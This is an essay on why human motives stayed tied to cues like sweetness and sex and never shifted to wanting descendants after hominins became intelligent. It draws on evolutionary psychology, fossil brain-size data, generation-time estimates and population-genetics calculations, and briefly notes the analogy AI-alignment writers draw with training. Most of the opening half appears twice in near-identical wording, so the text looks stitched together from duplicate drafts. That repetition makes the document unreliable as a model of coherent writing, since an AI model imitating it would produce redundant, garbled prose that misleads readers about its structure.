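# Why natural selection did not re-aim human drives at abstract goals after intelligence evolved

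## Why drives that outlasted the rise of intelligence are a puzzle

Natural selection is the process by which heritable designs that lead to more reproduction become common while rival designs die out. It shaped the human brain and, through it, what people want: food, sex, the company of those they love, and the good opinion of their neighbours. Very few people want, above everything else, to leave as many descendants as they can. In most animals this would need no explanation, because no fish or rabbit could form the idea of a descendant. But hominins (modern humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) came to reason about causes and to plan, and selection kept acting on them for a very long time afterwards. Their motives still stayed much as they had been and did not shift to reproduction itself, even though reproductive success had determined which motives survived.

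Human drives also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some writers treat evolution as a training process and humans as its product. Scott Alexander writes in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself that opening the fridge would help him satisfy it.

### Fitness, drives and cues

Fitness is the expected genetic contribution of a design to later generations. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of designs, not individuals, so a man with an excellent design may still die childless in a rockfall at twenty. Inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, so a full sister's child counts half as much as one's own. Inclusive fitness explains some otherwise puzzling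 traits. For example, a worker bee dies when her barbed sting tears out of her body, but genes for the sting can spread because the queen she defends carries copies of them.

A drive is an inborn source of reward or discomfort, such as hunger, pain or attachment to an infant. Drives respond to cues, which are signals the body or the senses can detect, such as sweetness or an infant's cry. Symons explains why, using sexual attraction as his example. He argues that selection could never have produced a mechanism that detects a person's age, only mechanisms that respond to visible features that went along with age for long enough in the past. He also reports Margie Profet's hypothesis that pregnancy sickness makes bitter and pungent tastes disgusting in the first three months, when plant and bacterial toxins most threaten the embryo. If Profet is right, the nausea protects the embryo even if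 the woman knows nothing about embryos or toxins.

Sweetness is a proxy goal. People want it for its own sake, and selection favoured this desire because sweetness used to correlate with fitness. An abstract goal, such as having many surviving descendants, is defined by a learned idea and cannot be recognised by a taste or sound.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, which is easily confused with the claim that people desire sex in order to have children. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides (1990) trace this confusion to the resemblance between feedback processes and goal-seeking. Natural selection is a feedback process, so people attribute its apparent "goal" to the organism it produced. Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation by its history, without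 reference to the organism's goals. An adaptation is a recurring set of characteristics that develops from genes interacting with stable features of the environment, and its genes spread because those characteristics promoted them better than the available alternatives did in past environments.

On Israeli kibbutzim, adults raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy, and the children later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that takes close association in the first years of life as a cue of kinship and reduces sexual desire accordingly. Among ancestral foragers, the cue was reliable and the mechanism prevented inbreeding. On the kibbutz, it put people off suitable partners, even though none of them was trying to avoid inbreeding.

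In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker points out the same mistake by the linguist Derek Bickerton. Bickerton had contrasted birds that mate outside the pair, which he thought were trying to have offspring, with human adulterers, who usually try to avoid having them. Pinker replies that the birds are trying to have sex, since they don't know that mating produces chicks. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) make the general point that organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers".

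People with plenty of food and access to contraception do not behave as though they were driven by a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. If they were, there would be little left to explain. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the varied social strategies within a species might all express a rule of this kind.

### How long the reasoning and the drives have overlapped

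Fossils do not preserve planning, so researchers usually use braincase volume as a stand-in for intelligence. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens. It finds that brain size increased between about 2 million and 1.5 million years ago, stayed flat for a long time, then increased again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) collects average volumes of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees, 959 for *Homo erectus* in Java and China, and about 1,500 for *Homo sapiens* of the last ice ages, which is more than the average today.

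Researchers disagree about what the growth in hominin brain size implies about thinking. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) find in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that most of the increase happened within species and was faster in more recent ones, which fits a story of steadily improving minds. Tattersall and colleagues argue that brains grew irregularly, and independently in separate lineages. They regard modern human thought as a departure from the trend that came with symbols and language, when the brain was already large.

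The origin of *Homo sapiens* is also hard to date. The Max Planck Society's *Early hominins from Morocco reveal an African lineage* describes fossils from a Casablanca quarry that put populations near the root of the lineage at 773,000 years ago. Genetic estimates place the last ancestor shared with Neanderthals between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to the species come from Jebel Irhoud, also in Morocco. The Natural History Museum's *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils discovered in Morocco* dates them to between 350,000 and 280,000 years ago, though the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks told Scientific American that he was not convinced they belong to the species. Signs of symbolic behaviour appear later. Archaeologists often cite the engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa, which are about 75,000 years old, and North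 African beads are older.

The scientific ideas are much more recent. Charles Darwin set out natural selection in 1859, and the biologist William Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964. Hominins could therefore have entertained an abstract goal for hundreds of thousands of years if a large brain was enough, or for perhaps a hundred thousand years if they needed language and symbols. But people could have wanted inclusive fitness under that description for only about sixty years.

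### Which goal selection might have aimed at

The strength of the puzzle depends largely on keeping those two spans separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, observes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness. The concept is also hard to pin down. It concerns the genetic variants that differ among members of a population, since in the ordinary sense a person shares most genes even with a chimpanzee. Tooby and Cosmides add in their 1990 paper that, under sexual reproduction, no single course of action is best for all of a person's genes, because different sets of genes pass to offspring by different routes. Mitochondrial genes, for instance, pass only through mothers. A good part of the reason hominins did not evolve to want inclusive fitness is that they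 had no concept of it.

The same answer does not work for the simpler goal of having children who live and have children of their own. To want that, a person needs the concepts of a child, death and growing up, and some idea of what helps or harms an infant. Knowing that sex leads to birth would help, though the evidence on how much ancestral people knew about this is indirect. The goal requires no knowledge of genetics, and it is a decent guide to fitness, far better than sweetness. If selection could have linked motivation to any idea, this looks like the obvious one, so we need to explain why that didn't happen.

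### Three grades of change

"Selection changed human motives" could mean several things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest change is to the strength of an existing drive, so that a lineage becomes hungrier or more protective of infants. Traits that vary along one dimension, like height, respond to selection fairly fast. Building something new is a far larger step, however useful it might be. In their 2015 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides compare the digestion of milk and cellulose. All mammals can digest milk in infancy, and some herding peoples evolved to keep the ability into adulthood. Forests full of cellulose surrounded hominins for millions of years, and the ability to digest it would have ended starvation, yet no human population evolved the enzymes.

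A second kind of change ties a drive to a new cue. Reduced sexual interest in childhood companions is an example, whenever it first arose. The cue can be complex, such as years of shared meals, but it still comes through the senses.

The most demanding change ties motivation to a learned idea, so that a person finds an act rewarding because she believes it will lead to surviving descendants. Only this is retargeting in the full sense, meaning a heritable change that makes motivation respond to an abstract goal instead of, or as well as, a cue. It can be distinguished from the lesser changes when the cue is present but no descendants will result. People with a stronger sex drive have more sex, but if contraceptives are available they may have no more children. People with a stronger response to infants may adopt one. A retargeted person would notice that the act would not lead to descendants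 and would lose interest, or at least feel the loss.

### Two hominins

We can compare two hypothetical women in one foraging band, at some point in the last hundred thousand years, who are equally healthy and equally clever. One has the usual drives and no wishes about descendants. The other, the planner, has no drives and wants only surviving descendants. She is rather like a creature that Yudkowsky imagines, which eats because it has concluded that reproduction requires food. Real retargeting would probably have kept the drives, but omitting them makes the comparison easier.

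On most days the planner and her neighbour behave alike. Both seek out honey, the planner because she expects stored fat to see her through the dry season and a pregnancy, and her neighbour because it is delicious. Both prefer healthy men who share their meat. Both get up when an infant cries at night, the planner because she knows that unfed infants die, and her neighbour because she cannot stand the sound.

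The two behave differently when a cue and its usual consequence no longer occur together. If a newborn is too weak to cry, the planner lies awake over a danger that her neighbour could sleep through. In a lean year, a planner nursing a one-year-old may refuse sex because she would lose that child if she had another. Her neighbour wants the man and doesn't plan the spacing of her births, though her body does much of it anyway, since nursing tends to suppress ovulation. When a stranger's orphan wails at the edge of camp, the neighbour feels an urge to help, while the planner works out how much feeding it would take from her own children.

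The planner does not always do better, because her plans are only as good as her beliefs. Suppose the older women tell her that a mother's first milk is harmful, as people in a number of societies have believed. She has no urge to feed it to her baby anyway, so she withholds it. She also has to work out things that her neighbour learns from hunger and pain. Yudkowsky himself raises this objection, noting that an agent that pursued inclusive fitness without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success would fail badly. He answers that the knowledge could in principle be inborn too, which is true, but it makes the required change much larger.

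Selection could therefore act on the difference between the two women only through the unusual days and the planner's mistakes. If both lived in a modern city, most days would be unusual in this sense. The neighbour would eat sweets and take the pill, while the planner would avoid sweets once they threatened her health and use the pill, if at all, to time her births.

### The evidence of modern life

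Real people behave like the neighbour. Pinker lists contraception, the adoption of unrelated children, vows of celibacy, pornography, and careers that delay childbearing. Some couples who could easily afford children decide to have none. Tooby and Cosmides point out in the 2015 chapter that many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. They also note that in a range of wealthy nations the people who can afford more children have fewer, and that hardly anyone envies the Hutterites, a religious community whose families average about ten children.

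This also happens outside cities. Symons draws on Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had only recently got tobacco and cannabis. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day to get a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers ended up poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives.

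Pinker finds it strained to explain all this as somehow serving reproduction, for example by supposing that the celibate raise their nieces and nephews or that priests have secret families. Sperm banks seem to me to settle the question, because a man who wanted descendants as such could hardly find an easier way to have them, yet few men donate.

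## Why drives that outlasted the rise of intelligence are a puzzle

Natural selection is the process by which heritable designs that lead to more reproduction become common while rival designs die out. It shaped the human brain and so what people want, including food, sex, the company of those they love, and the good opinion of their neighbours. Very few people want above all to leave as many descendants as they can. In most animals this would need no explanation, because they cannot form the idea of a descendant. But hominins (modern humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) came to reason about causes and to plan, and selection kept acting on them for a very long time afterwards. Their motives nonetheless stayed much the same and did not shift to leaving descendants, even though reproductive success had determined which motives survived.

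The case also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some writers treat evolution as a training process and humans as its product. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that evolution gave him hunger, and that he worked out for himself that opening the fridge would deal with it.

### Fitness, drives and cues

Fitness is the expected genetic contribution of a design to later generations. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of designs, not individuals. A man killed by a rockfall at twenty may have had an excellent design even though he left no children. Inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, so a full sister's child counts half as much as one's own. Genes for a worker bee's barbed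 sting can therefore spread even though stinging tears her apart, because the queen she defends carries copies of them.

A drive is an inborn source of reward or discomfort, such as hunger, pain or attachment to an infant. Drives respond to cues, which are signals that the body or senses can detect, such as sweetness or an infant's cry. Symons explains why, using sexual attraction as his example. He argues that selection could never have produced a mechanism that detects a person's age, only mechanisms that respond to visible features that correlated with age for long enough in the past. He also reports Margie Profet's hypothesis that pregnancy sickness makes bitter and pungent tastes disgusting in the first three months, when plant and bacterial toxins most threaten the embryo. If Profet is right, the nausea protects the embryo even when the woman knows nothing about embryos or toxins.

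Sweetness is a proxy goal. People want it for its own sake, and natural selection favoured this desire because sweetness used to correlate with fitness. An abstract goal, such as having many surviving descendants, is defined by a learned idea rather than by a taste or sound.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but it doesn't follow that people desire sex in order to have children. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) explains why the two claims are easily confused. Natural selection is a feedback process, and feedback processes look rather like goal-seeking, so people credit the organism with the "goal" of the process that produced it. The paper defines an adaptation as a recurring set of characteristics that develops from genes in interaction with stable features of the environment, and whose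 genes spread because those characteristics, in past environments, promoted them better than the available alternatives did. This definition does not mention the organism's own goals.

Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy, and the children later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that treats close association in the first years of life as a cue of kinship and reduces sexual desire in response. Among ancestral foragers the cue was reliable, so the mechanism made inbreeding less likely. On the kibbutz it reduced attraction between people who would have been suitable partners, without any of them needing to think about inbreeding.

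In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes the linguist Derek Bickerton for the same confusion between what a behavior evolved to do and what the animal wants. Bickerton had contrasted birds that mate outside the pair, which he took to be aiming at offspring, with human adulterers, who usually try to avoid having them. Pinker replies that the birds are trying to have sex, since they don't know that it produces chicks. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) make the general point that organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers".

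People with plenty of food and easy access to contraception do not behave as though they were trying to raise as many children as possible. Yet some evolutionary researchers have thought that a goal like this might underlie behavior. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested in 1988 that the varied social strategies within a species might all express one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. If human motivation did contain such a rule, there would be little left to explain.

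### How long the reasoning and the drives have overlapped

Fossils do not preserve thought, so researchers usually use the volume of the braincase as a stand-in for intelligence. Philip Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens. He found that brain size grew between about 2 million and 1.5 million years ago, stayed flat for a long time, then grew again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average volumes of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees, 959 for *Homo erectus* in Java and China, and about 1,500 for *Homo sapiens* before the end of the last ice age, which is more than people average today.

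Researchers disagree about what the growth of hominin brains meant for thinking. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) find in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that most of the increase happened within species and was faster in more recent ones, which fits the view that minds improved steadily. Tattersall and colleagues interpret the record as showing that brains grew irregularly, and independently in separate lineages. They think modern human thought departed from the trend, emerging with symbols and language in a brain that was already large.

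It is also unclear when *Homo sapiens* began. According to the Max Planck Society, in *Early hominins from Morocco reveal an African lineage*, 773,000-year-old fossils from a Casablanca quarry may come from populations near the root of the lineage. Genetic estimates place the last common ancestor with Neanderthals between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to the species come from Jebel Irhoud, also in Morocco. The Natural History Museum, in *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils discovered in Morocco*, dates them to between 350,000 and 280,000 years ago, though the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in Scientific American, questioned whether they belong to the species. Signs of symbolic behaviour appear later. Archaeologists often cite the engraved ochre and shell beads of Blombos Cave in South Africa, which are about 75,000 years old, though North African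 beads are older.

The scientific ideas are far more recent. Charles Darwin set out natural selection at length in 1859, and the biologist William Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964. Hominins could have entertained an abstract goal for hundreds of thousands of years if a large brain was enough, and for perhaps a hundred thousand or so if language and symbols were needed. But people have been able to want inclusive fitness explicitly for only about sixty years.

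### Which goal selection might have aimed at

A good part of the reason hominins did not evolve to want inclusive fitness is that they had no concept of it for a desire to attach to. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. The concept is also hard to define. It concerns the genetic variants that differ among members of a population, rather than all the genes they share, since a person shares most genes even with a chimpanzee. Tooby and Cosmides add in their 1990 paper that under sexual reproduction no single course of action is best for all of a person's genes, because different sets of genes pass to offspring by different routes. Genes in the cell's mitochondria, for example, pass only through mothers.

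The same answer does not work for the plainer goal of having children who live and have children of their own. To want that, a person needs the notions of a child, death and growing up, and some idea of what helps or harms an infant. Knowing that sex leads to birth would help, though the evidence on how much ancestral people knew about this is indirect. The goal requires no knowledge of genetics, and it is a decent guide to fitness, far better than sweetness. If selection could have linked motivation to any idea, this one seems the obvious choice, so its failure to do so needs explaining.

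### Three grades of change

"Selection changed human motives" could mean several things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest change for selection to make is in the strength of an existing drive, so that a lineage becomes hungrier or more protective of infants. Traits that vary along one dimension, like height, respond to selection fairly fast. Building a new trait is a much larger step, however useful the trait would be. Tooby and Cosmides, in the 2015 chapter, compare the digestion of milk and cellulose. All mammals can digest milk in infancy, and some herding peoples evolved to keep the ability into adulthood. No human population evolved the enzymes to digest cellulose, although hominins lived among forests full of it for millions of years and digesting it would have ended starvation.

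Tying a drive to a new cue is a harder change. One example, whenever it first arose, is reduced sexual interest in childhood companions. The cue may be complex, such as years of living close together, but it still comes through the senses.

The most demanding change ties motivation to a learned idea, so that a person finds an act rewarding because she believes it will lead to surviving descendants. Only this is retargeting in the full sense, meaning a heritable change that makes motivation respond to an abstract goal instead of, or as well as, a cue. It can be distinguished from the lesser changes when the cue no longer leads to descendants. People with a stronger sex drive have more sex, but if contraceptives are available they may have no more children. People with a stronger response to infants may adopt one. A retargeted person would notice that the act would not lead to descendants and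 would lose interest, or at least feel the loss.

### Two hominins

Suppose two equally healthy and clever women lived in the same foraging band sometime in the last hundred thousand years. One has the usual drives and no wish concerning descendants. The other, the planner, has no drives and wants only surviving descendants. She resembles a creature Yudkowsky imagines, which eats because it has concluded that reproduction requires food. If selection had re-aimed human motivation at descendants, it would probably have left the drives in place, but the comparison is easier if the planner has none.

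On most days the planner and her neighbour behave alike. Both seek out honey, the planner because she reckons that stored fat will see her through the dry season and a pregnancy, and her neighbour because it is delicious. They prefer the same sort of man, one who is healthy and generous with his meat. When an infant cries at night they both get up, the planner because she knows that unfed infants die and her neighbour because she cannot stand the sound.

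The planner and her neighbour behave differently when a cue stops going along with its usual consequence. If a newborn is too weak to cry, the planner lies awake over a danger that her neighbour could sleep through. In a lean year, while nursing a one-year-old, the planner may refuse sex because she expects that another birth would mean losing the child she has. Her neighbour wants the man and doesn't plan the spacing of her births, though nursing does much of the spacing anyway because it tends to hold back ovulation. When a stranger's orphan wails at the edge of camp, the neighbour feels an urge to help, while the planner works out how much feeding it would take from her own children.

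The planner does not always do better, because her beliefs may be wrong. If the older women tell her that a mother's first milk is harmful, as people in a number of societies have believed, she has no urge to give it anyway, so she withholds it. She also has to work out from scratch things that her neighbour learns from hunger and pain without having to reason. Yudkowsky himself raises this objection about inclusive fitness, saying that an agent that pursued it without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success would fail badly. He answers that the knowledge could in principle be inborn too, which is true, but that would make the required change much larger.

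Selection could therefore favour one woman over the other only because of the unusual days or the planner's mistakes. In a modern city, most days would be unusual in this way. The neighbour would eat sweets and take the pill, while the planner would avoid sweets once they threatened her health and use the pill, if at all, to time her births.

### The evidence of modern life

Real people behave much more like the neighbour. Pinker lists contraception, the adoption of unrelated children, vows of celibacy, pornography, and careers that delay childbearing. Some couples who could easily afford children decide to have none. In the 2015 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides point out that many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. They also note that in a range of wealthy nations the people who can afford more children choose to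 have fewer, and that other people are not especially fascinated by accounts of the Hutterites, a religious community whose families average about ten children.

Drives can work against reproduction outside cities too. Symons draws on Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently gained access to tobacco and cannabis. To get enough to last twelve hours, some Efe whom Bailey knew walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives.

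Pinker finds it strained to argue that all this somehow serves reproduction, for example because the celibate help to raise their nieces and nephews or priests have secret families. Such arguments also struggle to explain why most men don't donate to sperm banks, which would be one of the easiest ways to have descendants for a man who wanted them as such. These facts rule out having descendants as the master goal. They are compatible with a weaker wish for children alongside the drives, which plenty of people plainly have and which selection may have strengthened. They also don't show whether a planner who aimed at having descendants would have left more of them than a neighbour who followed her drives in ancestral settings, where the two mostly did the same things.

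Four explanations have been proposed, and more than one could be true. Hominins may have been able to think about descendants for too few generations for a change as complicated as re-aiming their drives to evolve, which is the explanation Yudkowsky favours. The old drives may have become so entangled with the rest of brain development that any mutation loosening them did more harm than good. Genes may be unable to attach reward to an idea that each person has to learn. Or the change may have brought no benefit, because ancestral people who followed their drives already left about as many surviving descendants as they could have by planning.

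## The view that evolution had too few generations

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this explanation in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, available on Read the Sequences. He grants that a creature like the planner, which wants only descendants, could exist in principle. It would even be curious if it believed that idle investigation tends to be useful. He argues that people are not like this because rewards existed long before planning, which evolved as a better way of getting them.

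For millions of years before any hominin could plan, animals learned by reinforcement, which means repeating whatever has led to a reward. An ape that could not foresee a lean season could still carry genes that made fat taste good, and those genes spread because fat helped children survive lean seasons. In a companion essay, *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, Yudkowsky explains why the rewards come so early in the chain of events. A squirrel that eats a nut stores fat, survives the winter, mates and has young, but no squirrel can foresee that sequence. An animal also could not learn much from the end of the sequence. A bird would hardly improve its wing strokes by adjusting them according to how many eggs it later laid, because the eggs come long after the stroke. It learns instead from the lurch it feels at once.

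Hominins who could reason about consequences in general used that ability to get food, sex and the other things they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack", far simpler than building a creature that maximises fitness from scratch. Some planning is older than hominins. The companion essay cites a 1970 experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two keys. One key opened a transparent box that held the key to another box, and so on through five boxes to a piece of food. The other key began a chain that did not lead to food. The chimpanzees learned to pick the right key, so they could plan several steps ahead to get food.

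Yudkowsky writes that an engineer who had just invented planning would have thrown out the old reward machinery and replaced it with a statement that fatty food and sex usually help reproduction, leaving the planner to work out the rest. Natural selection cannot carry out such a redesign because it has no foresight and works only on mutations that happen to arise, each of which has to spread by leaving more copies of itself than its rivals. Yudkowsky allows that "maybe in a billion years" selection would produce true fitness maximisers. He mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about an intelligent species that stayed biological for too long and was turning into fitness maximisers.

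The essay contains two explanations that are easy to confuse. The first is that a redesign takes many steps and hominins had time for only a few. The second, the lock-in explanation, is that the old reward system is so bound up with everything else that altering it does damage. This could remain true however long evolution went on, and it needs separate evidence. The first explanation depends on how many generations there were and how many the change would have needed, and the essay gives neither number.

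### How many generations there were

Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated the ages of past parents from DNA. They used data from 1,247 Icelandic families to measure how the mixture of new mutations that parents pass on changes with age. They then took 25.3 million variants that people carry today, with estimated dates of origin, and used the mixture from each period to estimate the parents' average age. They estimated an average generation time of 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4. Fathers averaged 30.7 years and mothers 23.2.

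At about 27 years per generation, the roughly 300,000 years since the Jebel Irhoud fossils contain about 11,000 generations. The number may be higher for some lineages, since Wang and colleagues find that the ancestors of today's non-African populations had generations of only 20 or 21 years, which would give nearly 15,000. The starting point matters more. If a wish for descendants needed symbols and language, and these are about 100,000 years old, there have been about 3,700 generations. If it needed only the larger brain that began to appear about 2 million years ago, there have been more than 70,000.

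Only about two generations have passed since Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness, so evolution has had too few generations to re-aim human drives at the abstract goal of inclusive fitness.

The view is also correct about much of modern behaviour. In a later essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky writes that contraception and other new technology came "in one very fast burst" compared with the speed of natural selection. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* quotes him and disputes that sex reliably produced offspring until contraception recently cut the connection. Whichever account is better, the pill has been available for only two or three generations, and selection can do little in that time. But a wish for surviving children would have been possible long before the pill, so the harder question is why it did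 not take over then.

### How fast a useful variant spreads

Suppose a mutation makes its carriers want surviving descendants, and they leave slightly more of them as a result. Biologists write the size of this advantage as *s*. If each copy of the new variant leaves 1.01 copies in the next generation for every one left by a copy of the old version, *s* is 0.01, or 1%. The time the variant needs to spread depends on both *s* and *N*, the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. The effective size is usually much smaller than a headcount, and geneticists commonly use 10,000 for humans.

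Each person carries two copies of most genes, so a new variant starts as one copy among 2*N*, a ratio of 1 to 20,000. The ratio of new copies to old ones then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. The variant has almost completely replaced the old version when the ratio reaches 20,000 to 1, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of 20,000 squared. That takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. Discover's *My fixations* gives this formula, while *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, on Read the Sequences, has ln(*N*) in place of ln(2*N*), which makes little difference.

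| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of escaping early loss | Generations to replace the old version | Years, at 26.9 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 400 | about 11,000 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,000 | about 53,000 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,000 | about 107,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 20,000 | about 530,000 |

The formula assumes that the variant spreads smoothly, which is not true when there are only a few copies of either the new variant or the old one. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, corrects for these two phases and finds that the total time depends surprisingly little on whether one copy of the variant has as much effect as two. Population size also matters little, because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. With ln(2*N*), raising the population from 10,000 to a million lengthens the time by a little less than half. Yudkowsky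 uses a million, his figure for the hunter-gatherer population, and gets 2,763 generations for a 1% advantage.

A variant with an advantage of 1% could have replaced its rival five times over in 11,000 generations. A variant with an advantage of 0.1% could not have fully replaced its rival in that time, but it would still have become common. It would make up half of all copies halfway through the replacement, and more than three quarters after 11,000 generations. If it made people want descendants above all else, most people would now have that drive. If the same variant had instead appeared 100,000 years ago, only 3,700 generations would have passed, and it would account for only about one copy in 500. Lack of time alone could therefore have stopped the spread of such a variant only if its advantage was well below 1% or it appeared very late. Much of the case against the explanation from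 time depends on how large the advantage was in ancestral settings, which is a separate question.

### Surviving the first few generations

The table's second column describes a different obstacle: a useful new mutation can disappear by chance. It starts in a single person, who may die young or have children who all inherit the other copy of the gene. In a population of steady size, even a mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 36% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, and those that survive face similar odds again.

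J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of escaping early loss and spreading. Here *s* is the advantage that a single copy confers (*Adaptive fixations*, University of Utah teaching slides, 2024). A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 49 times out of 50.

A small enough advantage makes no practical difference. The Utah slides show simulated populations in which one variant has an advantage of 0.4% and both variants start out equally common. In populations of 25, the better variant won about half the time. In populations of 2,500, the worse variant never took over. As a rule of thumb, selection decides the outcome when the effective population size (*N*) times the advantage (*s*) is greater than 1, and otherwise chance does. For an effective population of 10,000, that threshold is an advantage of 0.01%.

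A mutation that disappears can arise again, but in a small population this may take a long time. In his essay, Yudkowsky assumes a population of a million and one copying error per 100 million letters of DNA per generation, and estimates that a particular mutation might recur every hundred generations. With 20,000 copies of the gene, the same error rate produces a given mutation about once every 5,000 generations. If each appearance has a 2% chance of success, the average wait for a successful one is 250,000 generations, or nearly seven million years.

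This long wait applies to a change in one exact letter of DNA, but most traits can change through many different letters in many genes. If any of a thousand letters would do, the average wait falls to about 250 generations, or under 7,000 years. Often there is no wait, because the population already contains variants that push the trait in the right direction. The view that evolution had too few generations therefore depends heavily on how many different mutations could have given someone a wish for descendants, and nobody knows this number.

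### Steps that are useless alone

The calculation gets much worse if the change needs several mutations, and how much worse depends largely on whether each is useful by itself. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, respond to the claim that evolution would need an impossible number of mutations. They imagine a genetic "word" of *L* letters, each with *K* possibilities. If all the letters had to come right together, that would take about *K* to the power *L* attempts. They show that if selection keeps each correct letter as it appears, the number falls to about *K* log *L*. With four possible letters and a word 100 letters long, that means fewer than 20 rounds of mutation instead of more than 10^60.

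Evolution takes longer when one genetic change is useful only once another is in place. Yudkowsky's example is a variant, B, that gives a 5% advantage to people who also carry another variant, A, and no advantage to anyone else. While only 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand, so B is unlikely to spread until A is common. If each step takes about a thousand generations, he concludes, a new complex adaptation takes several million years. At that rate, about eleven steps could happen one after another in 300,000 years. These estimates are a little too pessimistic, since B can begin to spread before everyone carries A, and unrelated variants can spread at the same time. But the example shows why there could have been enough time for a simple change and not for a mechanism with dozens of interdependent parts.

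In that example, A is useful from the start. If A does nothing until B arrives, selection cannot help it spread. Variants with no effect occasionally become universal by chance, but this takes about 4*N* generations, which for humans is 40,000 generations, or more than a million years. A useless first step was therefore unlikely to become universal and serve as a foundation for the next step in the time that hominins have been able to reason.

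A pair of mutations can arise faster if the second occurs in someone who carries the first, before the first has become universal. *Waiting for two mutations* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2008) analyses this route mathematically, using the example of a transcription factor, a protein that controls a gene by attaching to a short stretch of DNA near it. One mutation destroys a ten-letter attachment site, and a later mutation creates a new site nearby by correcting one letter of a near match. If the first mutation has no effect on fitness, the number of people carrying it rises and falls by chance. It usually dies out quickly, but occasionally it spreads to many people and lasts for a long time, which gives the second mutation many opportunities to occur.

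If the first mutation occurs at rate *u*₁ and the second at rate *u*₂, the average wait is 1/(2*N* *u*₁ √*u*₂) generations. Because *u*₂ is tiny, its square root is far larger, so the wait is much shorter than it would be if the formula used *u*₂ itself. Durrett and Schmidt (2009), in *Reply to Michael Behe*, say this square root is the main difference between their theory and the calculations of Behe, a biochemist who argues that Darwinian evolution has strict limits. Behe had assumed that the two mutations must occur almost at the same time.

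Even with the shortcut, the expected wait is far too long in humans. Durrett and Schmidt find that a few million years is long enough for the pair of mutations to arise in fruit flies, which have enormous populations, but that the wait in humans is more than 100 million years. For humans they use an error rate of one in 100 million per letter and 20,000 copies of the gene. With those values, the formula gives a wait of between eight and nine million generations. Only 11,000 generations were available, and the chance of getting such a pair in that time, about 300,000 years, is about one in 800. These figures cover only the wait for one person to carry both mutations. If the pair then gives a 1% advantage, it has a 2% chance of spreading, and the wait for a pair that does spread is about seven times longer.

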